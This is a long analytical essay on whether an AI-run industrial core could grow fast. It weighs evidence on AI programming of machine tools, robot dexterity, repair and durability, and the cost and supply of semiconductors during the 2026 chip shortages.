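The small model by itself scored below 10.6 percent, which is the score for leaving the metal uncut. GPT-6 Astra did very well for a general-purpose model with a budget of $2 per part and no feedback on its programs. The second row of the table is good evidence for Drexler's view that programming is straightforward to automate, though that result is due mostly to geometry software and standard workshop rules.

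A score of 97 percent doesn't mean that 97 percent of the parts are usable, because a housing is scrap if the other 3 percent of its surface is the hole for the bearing. A bearing may also need to fit to within a hundredth of a millimetre, and the score permits errors of up to a tenth. When *MillBill* halved the permitted error to a twentieth of a millimetre, its system's score fell to 89.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra's to 90.2 percent.

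The simulation also leaves out clamping, vibration, bending and tool wear. The models failed on clamping and vibration in 2025, so the test can't show whether they have improved there. It covers only metal cutting, which engineers can simulate quite accurately. They have no good simulation for many other factory processes.

### Results from working factories

Measured results from factories are scarce, and the figures that exist come mostly from vendors. Theo Saville heads CloudNC, which makes AI software for programming machine tools. In *The hidden bottleneck holding back American manufacturing isn't machines — it's knowledge*, Saville (2026) writes that the software speeds up programming in hundreds of American factories. He doesn't say by how much, or whether the factories make more parts as a result.

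*Toward deep automation* quotes a BBC report with a more dramatic figure. A Chinese company wanted to sell a chess-playing robot, but the arm to move the pieces would have pushed the price to around $40,000. The company says that using AI for some of the engineering brought the cost down to $1,000. This claim does not separate the savings due to AI from those due to choosing a simpler arm, and an arm that lifts chess pieces can be much weaker and less accurate than one that loads a lathe.

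The case for AI is stronger in factory software. anithite wrote in January 2026 that AI could already do much of the engineer's own work from the previous few years, including connecting machines to computers, collecting their data and automating their setup. Faulty code for loading pallets had repeatedly stopped automated machine tools, and the engineer expected a coding model to fix that sort of problem on the first attempt. Better records from the machines would also show which changes were making a process worse.

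### Know-how that nobody has written down

Much of what machinists know is not in any book. The brass part was long and thin, so it would bend or vibrate under the cutter. Textbooks recommend several light cuts, but an experienced machinist might start with a bar four times as thick as the finished part and cut to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut bar supports the metal until the cutter has gone by. Machinists tend to learn this from a mentor, and Gemini never suggested it.

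People learn such things by doing the job, which is slow and expensive. A beginner's mistakes can easily cost thousands of dollars, and a bad collision can cost hundreds of thousands. Some defects show up only years later, as a slightly higher rate of breakdowns. An AI model learning to write software can run its code and see at once whether it works, but checking a machining method is more expensive.

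Saville agrees that this knowledge is the main limit on factories, and argues that software can capture it. His company has spent ten years on the programming of machine tools alone, and he says the result may never be perfect or complete. If every trade took that long, a core with hundreds of industries would be very far off. But most of those ten years came before today's models, which may learn the next trade much faster.

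One suggestion is to have machinists wear cameras while they work and to record their machines' settings at the same time. The recordings would still leave out some of what machinists notice, such as a step of a fortieth of a millimetre, which a fingertip can feel but a camera would not pick up. An electronic gauge can measure much smaller steps, but someone has to know where to put it.

Human organisations aren't very good at keeping know-how either. anithite complains that the person who built a machine has often left the company and nobody still there knows how it works. Human beginners also have to repeat many of their predecessors' expensive mistakes, whereas an AI system could record every change and fault and pass what it learned from one machine to all the others.

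Feynman hoped that people would have to solve each difficult problem only once, or at most a few times, which would limit the human help his Autofacs needed. He admitted that he couldn't prove this. Standard designs would make it more likely, because identical lathes share many of their faults.

A core that simplified its machines would also give up some existing experience. Few people today have drawn fine wire through steel dies or built a machine tool that runs entirely on oil pressure, so recording the best machinists would leave gaps. AI would have to fill them by building the unfamiliar machines and finding out what goes wrong.

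## Who would assemble, install and repair the machines?

Even with a perfect design, someone has to bolt the new lathe together, set it on its foundation, connect the power and coolant, and change a bearing when it wears out. Like fault-finding, this physical work doubles whenever the core doubles.

In July 2026 Binder estimated how much work of this kind there would be. He assumed that AI could already do essentially anything a remote worker can do, and asked which tasks would still need a body.

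### The tasks in a growing economy

Binder started from the mix of industries in his fastest-growing economy and worked out which occupations those industries would need. Heavy-industry trades dominate the list, which includes almost no waiters, doctors or teachers. He then used O*NET, an American government database, to split each occupation into activities, weighted each activity by the number of people who do it, and sorted the activities by what a machine would need to take them over.

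| Kind of task | Share of tasks | What could take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | About 53% | Software |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and an AI driver |
| Perception, such as reading a gauge or judging a part | 8% | Fixed instruments, drones and small walking robots |
| Manual work | 33% | Robot arms, grippers and special machines |

The remote tasks are mostly record-keeping, paperwork and coordination. Automated driving is already well advanced, with driverless taxis in American cities and driverless trucks in mines, though the taxi company Waymo still has to map each new city and adapt its software to it.

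Half of the manual work is in factories, 32 percent is outdoor work such as construction, and 18 percent is maintenance and repair, which also includes much of the installation of new equipment. Maintenance and repair make up only about 6 percent of all the labour, manual or not, but Binder expects them to be among the hardest jobs to automate because every breakdown is different.

The worker numbers and lists of activities come from official statistics. Binder himself sorted the activities by type of task and the occupations into factory, outdoor and maintenance work. He calls the grouping of occupations approximate, since factory workers also repair machines and maintenance workers do a lot of routine servicing.

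A bigger weakness is that the method counts activities instead of hours. Suppose the database lists ten activities for welders, and four of them are manual. Welding then counts as 40 percent manual, even if welders spend 80 percent of the day on those four. The true manual share of working time could be well above a third.

### What people still do in automated factories

Factory work should be the easiest manual work to automate, because engineers can arrange the building, machines and flow of parts to suit robots. In the 1980s, General Motors tried to run a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, without people. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026) reports that the robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers properly, and that the company eventually closed the plant.

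Factories around the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. Most are arms that repeat programmed motions in a fixed place. Binder notes that setting one up costs several times as much as the arm itself, so companies mainly use them for jobs that hardly vary.

Siemens has gone much further at its factory in Amberg, Germany, which makes 1,500 variants of machine controllers. The Economist reports that the factory produces about 20 times as much as it did when it opened in 1989, with roughly the same number of workers. Its output has therefore grown by an average of 8 to 9 percent a year for over three decades. But the factory buys its chips and many other parts, so its suppliers may have hired people to keep up.

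Workers at Siemens's Amberg factory monitor and control production from computers attached to the machines. At the company's Erlangen factory, driverless trolleys supply stations where people work beside robots. Automatic screwdrivers can detect a crossed thread and ultrasonic welders can join wires, but a person usually still positions the parts. Even a plant that runs unattended for a whole shift, as Fanuc's robot factory did, needs people to clear the faults that have built up.

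The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects this division of labour to last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR, he argues that a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid. He thinks it makes sense to let the simple robot do 95 to 99 percent of the job and pay someone to bring it boxes of parts and repair it.

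Binder thinks AI could take over the remaining few percent as well. The arms would run programmed motions most of the time, and a more capable model would step in when something went wrong. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, already works partly this way, but it calls a person for help. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review from early 2026, puts the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99 percent and possibly at 99.9 percent. At 300 items an hour, 99 percent reliability would mean three calls an hour, and 99.9 percent would mean about one every three hours.

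### Four hard jobs

A wire harness is the bundle of cables and connectors that links a machine's motors and sensors to its controller. Machines can cut and strip the wires, attach the metal terminals and wrap the bundle in tape, but Binder found none that can lay out a whole harness. Cables bend unpredictably as a robot moves them, so the robot has to keep correcting its movements. *SILO* (2026), a study of cable-routing robots, notes that an earlier learning method needed thousands of demonstrations.

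Plugging in a cable is easier for a robot than routing it. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoid robots to push connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and it claims they are 99 percent reliable at human speed. But when Epoch AI reviewed the field, no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a cramped PC case.

Designers can also get rid of most of the cables. If a machine has 20 motors and 40 sensors, each with its own cable to the control cabinet, someone has to route 60 long cables. If the motors and sensors share one line for power and data, most of the connections can be short and straight, and guide pins can line up the plugs as the modules slide together. But every motor and sensor then needs its own electronics, so the core would have to buy more chips.

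Flexible sheets are hard to handle for much the same reason as cables. According to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the Chinese sewing-robot maker Aitu says its robots successfully separate pieces of one type of fabric 97 percent of the time. At 300 pieces an hour, that would mean nine failures an hour. A robot trained on one material may also struggle with another.

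An automated core would need little clothing. It would handle flexible sheets mainly as gaskets and insulation, and both have substitutes that suit robots better. A robot can squeeze a bead of sealant onto a joint instead of fitting a gasket, and coat the slots of a motor with resin instead of lining them with paper. Changing these products looks much cheaper than building a robot that can handle any flexible sheet.

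Before equipment can be installed, the building has to go up. Excavators, cranes and concrete pumps already do most of the heavy work, but people still join buried pipes, tie reinforcing bars and guide hanging steel beams into place. Binder thinks machines could do all of this because the pieces are large and the work is coarse. He says suitable robots are lacking because no software is capable enough to run them. But he did not grade the tasks one by one, so his case is weak for construction, the largest industry in his fastest-growing economy.

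Fitting out the inside of a plant is harder, because pipes, ducts and cables run differently in each one. Robots are still poor at assembling things from different kinds of parts. Epoch AI describes a robot that helps assemble a simple shelf, but it handles only one type of plank, and a person drives all the screws.

Prefabrication moves much of this work into a factory. Builders already ship complete, tested rooms of electrical equipment and lower them into place as single units. Factories in the core could similarly mount several machine tools on a steel frame and connect their pipes and wiring before shipping. Installation would then mostly involve lowering the frame into place with a crane and connecting a few large plugs. This would require more steel and heavier transport, but the core should have plenty of steel.

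Repairs in cramped places may be the last to be automated, according to Binder. A mechanic sometimes has to undo a bolt behind a flange, or find a connector at the back of a cabinet, entirely by feel, and today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. Strength is less of a problem, since a robot that needs to push hard can clamp itself to something solid.

Designers of new equipment can avoid most of these repairs by making the whole module easy to pull out, so that a robot can swap it and mend the old one on a bench. Airlines and data centres already work this way. The method requires spare modules. In the hypothetical core that grows at 40 percent a year without wages or robots, spares that added 5 percent to its capital would lower growth to about 38 percent. That small loss is worth accepting to remove a job that might otherwise need people.

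None of this helps with the old machines that a core would start with. Binder expects their owners to scrap some and keep paying people to repair others. He guesses that a few percent of all tasks would be impossible to automate with today's robots, mainly blind repairs, cable routing and the most delicate handling.

### How good do the hands have to be?

Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) gives the best-known argument that robots are far from replacing manual workers. Brooks's companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to two-armed factory machines. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In one experiment he describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

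Brooks argues that companies training humanoids on videos of people at work are collecting the wrong data, because the videos record how hands move but not what they feel. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to record them and which parts of the signal mattered, and nobody has done the same for touch. He therefore thinks it will be more than ten years before anyone profits from humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

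Binder replies that most jobs don't need hands like ours. Some people with permanently numb fingers learn to guide their hands by eye, and amputees farm and weld using a hook with two rigid prongs. A screwdriver can also be built into a machine's arm, so the machine doesn't have to grip it.

The match experiment gives both of them some support. The woman eventually lit the match, and a robot that takes four times as long as a person can make up the difference by working day and night. But she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had handled small objects all her life. A robot with a simple gripper has neither advantage, so the experiment probably overstates how well it would do.

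Brooks argues against the idea that humanoids can take over people's jobs without any change to the workplace. His argument is strong for repairs to existing equipment but much weaker for a new factory, where engineers can choose parts that a robot can see and grip. He also says that nobody has built jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industry. Every extra joint can wear or drift out of adjustment (CleanTechnica, 2025), which is another reason to redesign the job for a simple gripper.

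### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Companies shipped more than 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the market-research firm IDC (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) cites a Chinese industry body's much higher count for the first half, over 40,000 from China alone. The two first-half counts can both be right only if they use different definitions of a humanoid.

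Few of these robots do industrial work. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, 13 percent, or about 2,900 robots, went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and training-data collection. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot that, of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025, at most a few thousand are really working.

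Robot prices vary widely. Unitree's G1 lists at $13,500 and 1X's NEO at $20,000, but both are light machines. Agility, an American company whose robots work in warehouses, has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, or $300,000 each, although that may cover more than the hardware. The $30,000 per body in Binder's growth calculation is closer to the prices of the light robots than to Agility's, which is ten times higher.

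A robot can already do a narrow, repetitive job faster than a worker. Xinhua reports that PIABOT's G2 robot cuts screw threads in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a person takes about 18. PIABOT also says that a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without an error. But UBTech admitted in January 2026 that its newest factory humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a commentary from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

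Robots do much worse across a variety of jobs. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026) describes 15 household tasks that a roboticist set as a challenge in 2025, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old. The startup Physical Intelligence managed ten of them within four months, but its robot succeeded in only 52 percent of attempts and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. It also needed hours of training for a single task; turning a sock inside out, for instance, took 176 successful examples.

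Robots are getting quicker to train. In August 2026 the startup Generalist announced a model that could do a new task after one human demonstration, and another startup, Skild AI, soon announced the same for tasks of up to ten minutes. Quick training matters a great deal for a core that makes small numbers of many different parts, because hours of demonstrations for each part would be impractical. However, a robot that learns a task from one demonstration may still do it unreliably.

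There is little evidence about how long humanoids run between failures. In November 2026, two Xiaomi humanoids sorted parts for an eight-hour factory shift with no reported malfunctions (Neely 2026, *Automation exception logs (robotics)*). That is only 16 hours of robot work, and robots that broke down once every 16 hours on average would get through such a trial more than a third of the time. In the same week, AGIBOT put six humanoids to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours, and four of them finished. One of the other two walked out of the shop after it couldn't get around a full rubbish bin.

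The known mechanical faults are rather ordinary. Unitree's G1 can carry loads for 5 to 15 minutes before its motors need about 10 minutes to cool. Some of Agility's robots began to collapse when they crouched because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until a cable came loose. Reflex Robotics is aiming for joints that last 20 million bends, according to Life.ru's (2026) summary of an Economist article. At one bend every two seconds, such a joint would last about 11,000 hours, or 15 months of continuous use.

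### Who repairs the robots?

Lee's main objection to robot workers is that they aren't durable enough. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth having. He once thought Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, were about to appear everywhere. Six years later they hadn't, and he suspects poor reliability, repair work and thin profits limited their spread.

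Cotra thinks the bottleneck for robots is more likely to be their brains than their bodies, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Binder largely agrees. He adds that companies have had little reason to build strong, durable bodies that no software could use, and that industrial arms already lift up to 2,300 kilograms and come in sealed versions for foundries. He argues that if a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job.

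Operating a robot by remote control is a fair test of what its hardware can do, but not of how long it will last. Better AI might have found Agility's loose cable sooner, but it wouldn't stop a small motor from overheating under a heavy load. Lee is right that humanoids are not yet durable enough. His objection applies less to robot arms that are bolted down and plugged in, which could do most of a core's factory work. He also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs.

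How durable the core's robots must be depends on who repairs them. Suppose a robot runs for 160 hours and then needs an 8-hour repair, so each cycle takes a week. A mechanic who works 40 hours a week can look after five such robots. If the robots work at half human speed, those five do the work of ten people who also work 40 hours a week. So even robots that break down every week could replace nine workers in ten, but the number of mechanics would have to double each time the core doubled in size.

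If the robots repair one another, also at half human speed, each repair takes 16 hours, and repairs take up a tenth of the robots' working time. The core then needs no human mechanics. If each robot broke down every 16 hours, repairs would take up all of their working time.

Spare parts would slow a core's growth only moderately. If a $20,000 robot needed a repair every week and each repair used $100 of parts, a year's parts would cost 26 percent of the robot's price. In the invented core with robots, that would lower growth from 30 to about 25 percent. A core could therefore use robots that often break down, as long as other robots can repair them. Repair is thus one of the first jobs its designers should make easy for machines, starting with the robots' own joints and cables.

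## Would semiconductors hold the core back?

A core's robots and machine tools all need chips, which its metalworking industries can't make. Whether buying chips would slow the core down depends partly on the kind, because the chips in a lathe are very different from those that run an AI model.

Every motor needs a controller and power electronics. The controller is usually a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, which calculates how much current the motor should get. Power transistors then switch the current on and off thousands of times a second. Machines also need sensors to measure position, force and temperature, or to take pictures. AI that designs the machines, directs the robots and finds faults would need advanced chips, most of them in data centres.

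Most of the chips inside machines could be old designs. In the early 1980s, factories ran machine tools on processors whose smallest features were about a hundred times wider than those on today's chips. Power transistors gain little from finer features because they carry large currents. Cameras are harder to make with old methods, but many machines can use a simple position gauge instead.

Old chip designs would not work for AI. Intel's 8051, a popular microcontroller from 1980, had about 60,000 transistors, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. Matching the transistor count of one H100 would take more than a million 8051s, and they would run far more slowly.

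### The chips in one machine

According to MarketPublishers' *Global CNC Controller System Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*, manufacturers made about 750,000 machine-tool controllers in 2025, at an average price of about $4,674. *Computer Numerical Control (CNC) System Global Market Insights 2025* estimates that control systems make up 20 to 30 percent of a machine tool's cost.

The 20 to 30 percent share for controls is hard to reconcile with the $3.5 billion total for all 750,000 controllers. Japan produced 901.3 billion yen of machine tools in 2024, or about $6 billion, according to *Machine Tool Production* (2025) by JMTBA, the country's machine tool trade association. At 20 to 30 percent, the controls for those machines would cost $1.2 to $1.8 billion. That is a third to a half of the $3.5 billion, but Japan makes a much smaller share of the world's machine tools. The 20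 to 30 percent probably includes motors and their drives, and a core could make much of that equipment itself.

*How Many Chips Does It Take to Build a Humanoid Robot?* (Xiao 2026) estimates that chips account for about 8 percent of the cost of an industrial robot's parts. If the same were true of a machine tool with $30,000 of parts, its chips would cost $2,400. That is probably too high, since a machine tool has far more iron per motor than a robot arm. If chips instead made up a quarter of the price of an average controller, they would cost about $1,200. A machine tool that sells for $50,000 might therefore contain $1,000 to $2,500 of chips, or 2 to 5 percent of its price.

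A humanoid robot contains 1,000 to 2,000 chips, about ten times as many as an ordinary industrial robot. Xiao estimates that chips account for 10 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts in 2025 and expects that share to reach 21 percent by 2031. For a robot with $30,000 of parts, the cost of chips would rise from $3,000 to about $6,400.

The German chipmaker Infineon estimates only about $500 of chips per humanoid. That figure excludes the expensive processors that run AI, according to All About Industries' *How Infineon powers the joints of humanoid robots with GaN*. AI processors, their memory and other chips that Infineon doesn't sell presumably account for most of the gap between $500 and $3,000.

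According to All About Industries, motor control accounts for almost half of a humanoid robot's chip costs. Infineon is promoting gallium nitride transistors for this job because they switch faster than silicon ones, which allows smaller circuits in cramped joints such as elbows and fingers. But the company's managers say silicon is still better value in many joints. An automated core could use silicon in nearly all its fixed machines.

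### The chips that run the AI

Binder assumes that data centres run the robots' AI, so the robots have no AI processors on board. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he prices a server with eight AI processors at about $275,000, or about $425,000 with the building, cooling, power supply and networking included.

He then uses a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that a quadrillion calculations a second could match a human brain. The server can do about 30 quadrillion. Since people work only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, Binder calculates that one installation could replace about 130 workers. The installation would cost about $3,300 per worker replaced. At his figure of $70,000 a year in pay per worker, it would earn back its cost in less than three weeks.

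A robot that does the work of four people needs four times as much computing as a robot that does the work of one, or about $13,000 of data-centre capital. Binder assumes that semiconductors make up 49 percent of data-centre capital, so about $6,400 of that would be chips.

| Equipment | Estimated cost of chips | Would older chips do? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tool selling for $50,000 | $1,000–2,500 | Yes, for nearly everything |
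| Industrial robot arm with $15,000 of parts | About $1,200 | Yes, for nearly everything |
| Humanoid body without AI processors | $500 or somewhat more | Mostly, except for cameras |
| Data-centre capacity for one humanoid | About $6,400 | No |

The last row is by far the least certain. Carlsmith's plausible range runs from one hundredth of his central estimate to 100 times that estimate. At the top of the range, one installation would replace only one or two workers, and computing would cost more than $300,000 per worker. Matching the brain's raw speed also doesn't guarantee that an AI model can do a person's job.

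With free labour and factories running around the clock, Binder's fully automated economy would grow at a rate of 0.85 a year. Paying for robots and computing lowers the rate to 0.79, so the economy doubles every 10 or 11 months. If both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46 and doubling takes 18 months. Robot bodies probably cause more of that fall than computing does, because in his model they need twice as much capital for each dollar of physical labour they replace. Data centres make up only 0.5 percent of output in the central case.

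These results make computing look affordable even if Binder has underestimated its cost tenfold. But he had no separate figure for how much capital chip plants need per dollar of output, and used the average for electronics factories, which is almost certainly too low. He also assumes chip plants can expand as fast as everything else, so the calculation can't show what would happen if they fell behind.

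### From quartz to a working chip

Chip making begins with quartz, which a furnace turns into silicon that is 98 or 99 percent pure. That is pure enough for alloys but not for chips, so refiners turn the silicon into a gas, distil it, and grow solid silicon from it, leaving no more than about one impurity atom in a billion. They melt this silicon in a crucible of very pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Then they slowly pull out a single large crystal and saw it into thin discs called wafers. The gases, acids and water that later touch the wafers must also be extremely clean.

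The plant builds the circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each patterned layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it, a step called lithography. A chemical developer washes away part of the film, and other machines etch the exposed areas, add material or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts.

Finer patterns generally need light with a shorter wavelength. To print the most advanced chips, a machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which makes them give off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors with bumps smaller than an atom then focus the light onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, for around $200 million or more each. Older machines that print simpler chips use ordinary ultraviolet light and lenses, but they must also align each layer with the last far more accurately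 than any lathe can cut.

An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps in about three months. A speck of dust at any of them can ruin it, and large chips are more likely to catch one. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the share of working chips:

share that work = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

Suppose a crude plant leaves one defect for every 2 square centimetres of wafer. About 95 percent of motor controllers with an area of a tenth of a square centimetre would work, but only 2 percent of AI chips with an area of 8 square centimetres would. With a fifth as many defects, the shares would be 99 and 45 percent. Designers of AI chips raise the usable share by including spare circuits. Still, a core's first plant could be good enough for motor controllers long before it could make AI chips, especially since a speck that breaks an AI chip's very fine wires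 may leave a motor controller's thicker ones intact.

A chip plant also depends on many other specialised companies. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make much of the equipment that deposits and etches layers. A few Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive film for advanced chips. These companies have their own suppliers of vacuum pumps, valves, lasers and ultrapure chemicals. Even the chips of the 1980s needed about two dozen unusual, very pure materials, so the core would need a chemical industry before it could make them.

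### What a chip plant costs

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first large plant in Arizona in April 2021 and began volume production at the end of 2024. In March 2025 it raised its planned spending in Arizona to $165 billion, for six chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. The American memory maker Micron broke ground on a plant in New York State in January 2026 and expects its first output around 2030.

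Plants for older chips are cheaper but not much quicker to build. TSMC and its partners built one in Kumamoto, Japan, to make the kinds of chips used in cars and factory equipment. Construction began in April 2022, with crews working day and night, and production started 32 months later. The plant cost about $8.6 billion.

The invented core, without wages or robots, doubles every 1.7 years. At that rate it would more than triple in three years, and planners would have to size its chip plant for that larger core. Even then, a standard plant might be far too big. The Kumamoto plant's planned capacity is 55,000 wafers a month, each 30 centimetres across. If a machine tool used 200 chips with an average area of a tenth of a square centimetre, the plant could supply more than 20 million machine tools a year, about 30 times the number of controllers the world made in 2025. But a single plant can't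 make every kind of chip, and power transistors usually come from different plants, so the core would need several plants and would use only a small fraction of each one's capacity.

### The case for buying

If each $50,000 machine tool contained $1,000 to $2,500 of chips, the core would have to sell one machine in every 20 to 50 to pay for the chips. If automation made the machines 75 percent cheaper but chip prices stayed the same, it would have to sell one in every 5 to 12, a noticeable but tolerable drain. Finished control systems cost several times as much as bare chips, so the core should buy bare chips and make its own circuit boards and motor drives where it can.

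Transport is no obstacle either. If each of a machine tool's 200 chips weighed a gram, the chips for a thousand machine tools would weigh 200 kilograms and fit in a van. Even a remote site could keep several years' supply in one room, though money spent on the stockpile could not go into new machines.

A core could also grow for years before it used much of the world's supply of controllers. If it started by making 1,000 machine tools a year and doubled its output every 1.7 years, it would take about 16 years to need as many controllers as the world made in 2025. If its output doubled every 10 or 11 months, as in Binder's economy, it would take about eight years.

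By Binder's figures, a core that did the work of a million people would add little to demand for AI chips, since it would need 7,700 server installations, at a cost of $3.3 billion. That is less than half a percent of the roughly $718 billion that the research firm TechInsights expects the four largest American cloud companies to make in capital investments in 2026, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *AI investment expected to drive semiconductor industry past $2 trillion by 2027*. If the core needed a hundred times as much computing, the cost would be nearly half of the four companies' expected spending, and the core would be competing with the largest buyers in the world.

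### The shortages of 2026

Chips are currently hard to get. In June 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand had outstripped the company's supply (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He also told shareholders that he would keep prices stable (Morales 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time…’*). If TSMC doesn't raise prices to match demand, it has to choose which customers to supply, and a new customer with plenty of money could still be served last.

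Other chipmakers can't easily fill the gap. Samsung failed to expand in time and Intel postponed much of its expansion, according to Rißka's *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reports that shortages of wafers, circuit boards, optical components and advanced packaging (which joins processors and memory into one unit) all limit the output of AI hardware.

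Memory chips show how slowly supply responds to price. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets…* (2026) reports that sales of DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 369 percent in a year to almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the amount shipped rose only about 4 percent. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to the same article. Memory makers expect supplies to stay tight into 2028 or later.

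The price increase alone would hardly affect a maker of machine tools. A controller with 2 gigabytes of memory needs one of those chips, so it would cost $39 more, or less than 1 percent of the average controller's price. A robot with 64 gigabytes needs 32 chips and would cost about $1,260 more. An AI server with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory needs 1,024 and would cost about $40,000 more.

Getting the chips at all is the bigger worry. Oxford Economics' *Global memory chip shortages continue to weigh on supply chains* (2026) expected makers of electrical machinery to be among the hardest hit, because chipmakers were moving capacity from ordinary memory to more profitable memory for AI. In July, *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* (Han, 2026) warned of longer waits for industrial systems. Carmakers were already trying to protect their supplies from AI companies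 with far more money (Huang, 2026, *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains*). By late October, industry sources expected the leading makers to cut DRAM supply by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). The makers are restricting shipments, so part of the shortage may be their choice.

Chip supply could still grow quickly over a decade. A plant takes about three years to build, so a price rise that began in late 2025 could not have brought much new capacity by September 2026. World chip-making capacity has recently grown by only 6 or 7 percent a year, but most of that growth came before the present rush.

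Chipmakers are now expanding much faster. By July 2026 TSMC had raised its forecast of the equipment it would buy that year to 1.9 times the original figure, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). It was building 13 plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. Cliff Hou, a senior vice-president at the company, said TSMC's suppliers were not prepared for this.

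*'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in December Wei jokingly blamed the makers of chip-making equipment for the lack of spare wafers, at an event that the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials attended. The complaint matters for a core because chip-making equipment is machinery. ASML's mirrors and light sources would be far beyond a young core, but vacuum chambers, pumps, frames and wafer-handling robots are much closer to what it makes. It could sell these to the equipment makers, which would earn money to buy chips and help increase the chip supply.

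### Rival buyers and export controls

A core would also have to compete with everyone else who wants cheap AI workers. Binder's server rents for about $140,000 a year. If it did the work of 130 people, it would replace $9.1 million of wages, or 65 times its rent. Banks and software companies would want such servers as much as factories would. Until chipmakers could meet the demand, buyers would bid up the rent, and much of what the core saved on wages would go to server owners and chipmakers.

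The core might need less of this computing than Binder assumes. A press that stamps the same panel all day can run on a microcontroller, with an AI model needed only when something goes wrong. Binder allots a full share of a server for each replaced worker, which makes sense for a humanoid doing varied work but is more than a simple automatic machine needs.

Governments can block sales however much the buyer offers to pay. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Dutch government had already withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. A core in Australia, a close American ally, could probably buy AI chips for as long as the alliance lasted, but a core in China would have a much stronger reason to depend on Chinese chip plants, even if they were worse.

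Supplies of cheap chips can be cut off too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple transistors and diodes, many of which cost a few cents. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and within weeks Honda had to stop production at a car plant in Mexico. Large stocks of these parts could help protect a core from such disruptions, as could circuits designed to accept chips from several makers.

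### The know-how in chip plants

In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from causing a particular defect.

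Intel's experience gives Lee some support. For decades the company has built new plants by copying a working one in close detail, down to the lengths of pipes, because engineers can't be sure which details matter. TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant in 2023, saying there weren't enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan. The plant later produced about the same share of working chips as TSMC's plants in Taiwan. So TSMC was able to transfer this knowledge to another country, but it did so by sending people who had it.

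Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on the work of Taiwanese technicians before anyone needs to do without the technicians, because automating that work would be profitable. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it could start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Chip plants keep detailed records that would be good training material for AI, but these records belong to a few companies that guard them closely. The core's builders would need to partner with a chipmaker or learn chipmaking themselves.

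Trial and error would be slow in a chip plant, however clever the AI. If a wafer takes three months to go through all its steps, engineers can see the final result of a change only four times a year. They can test short sequences of steps in days and try many variations at once, but some faults appear only in finished chips. The plant for older chips would also make trial and error faster, because its wafers go through fewer steps.

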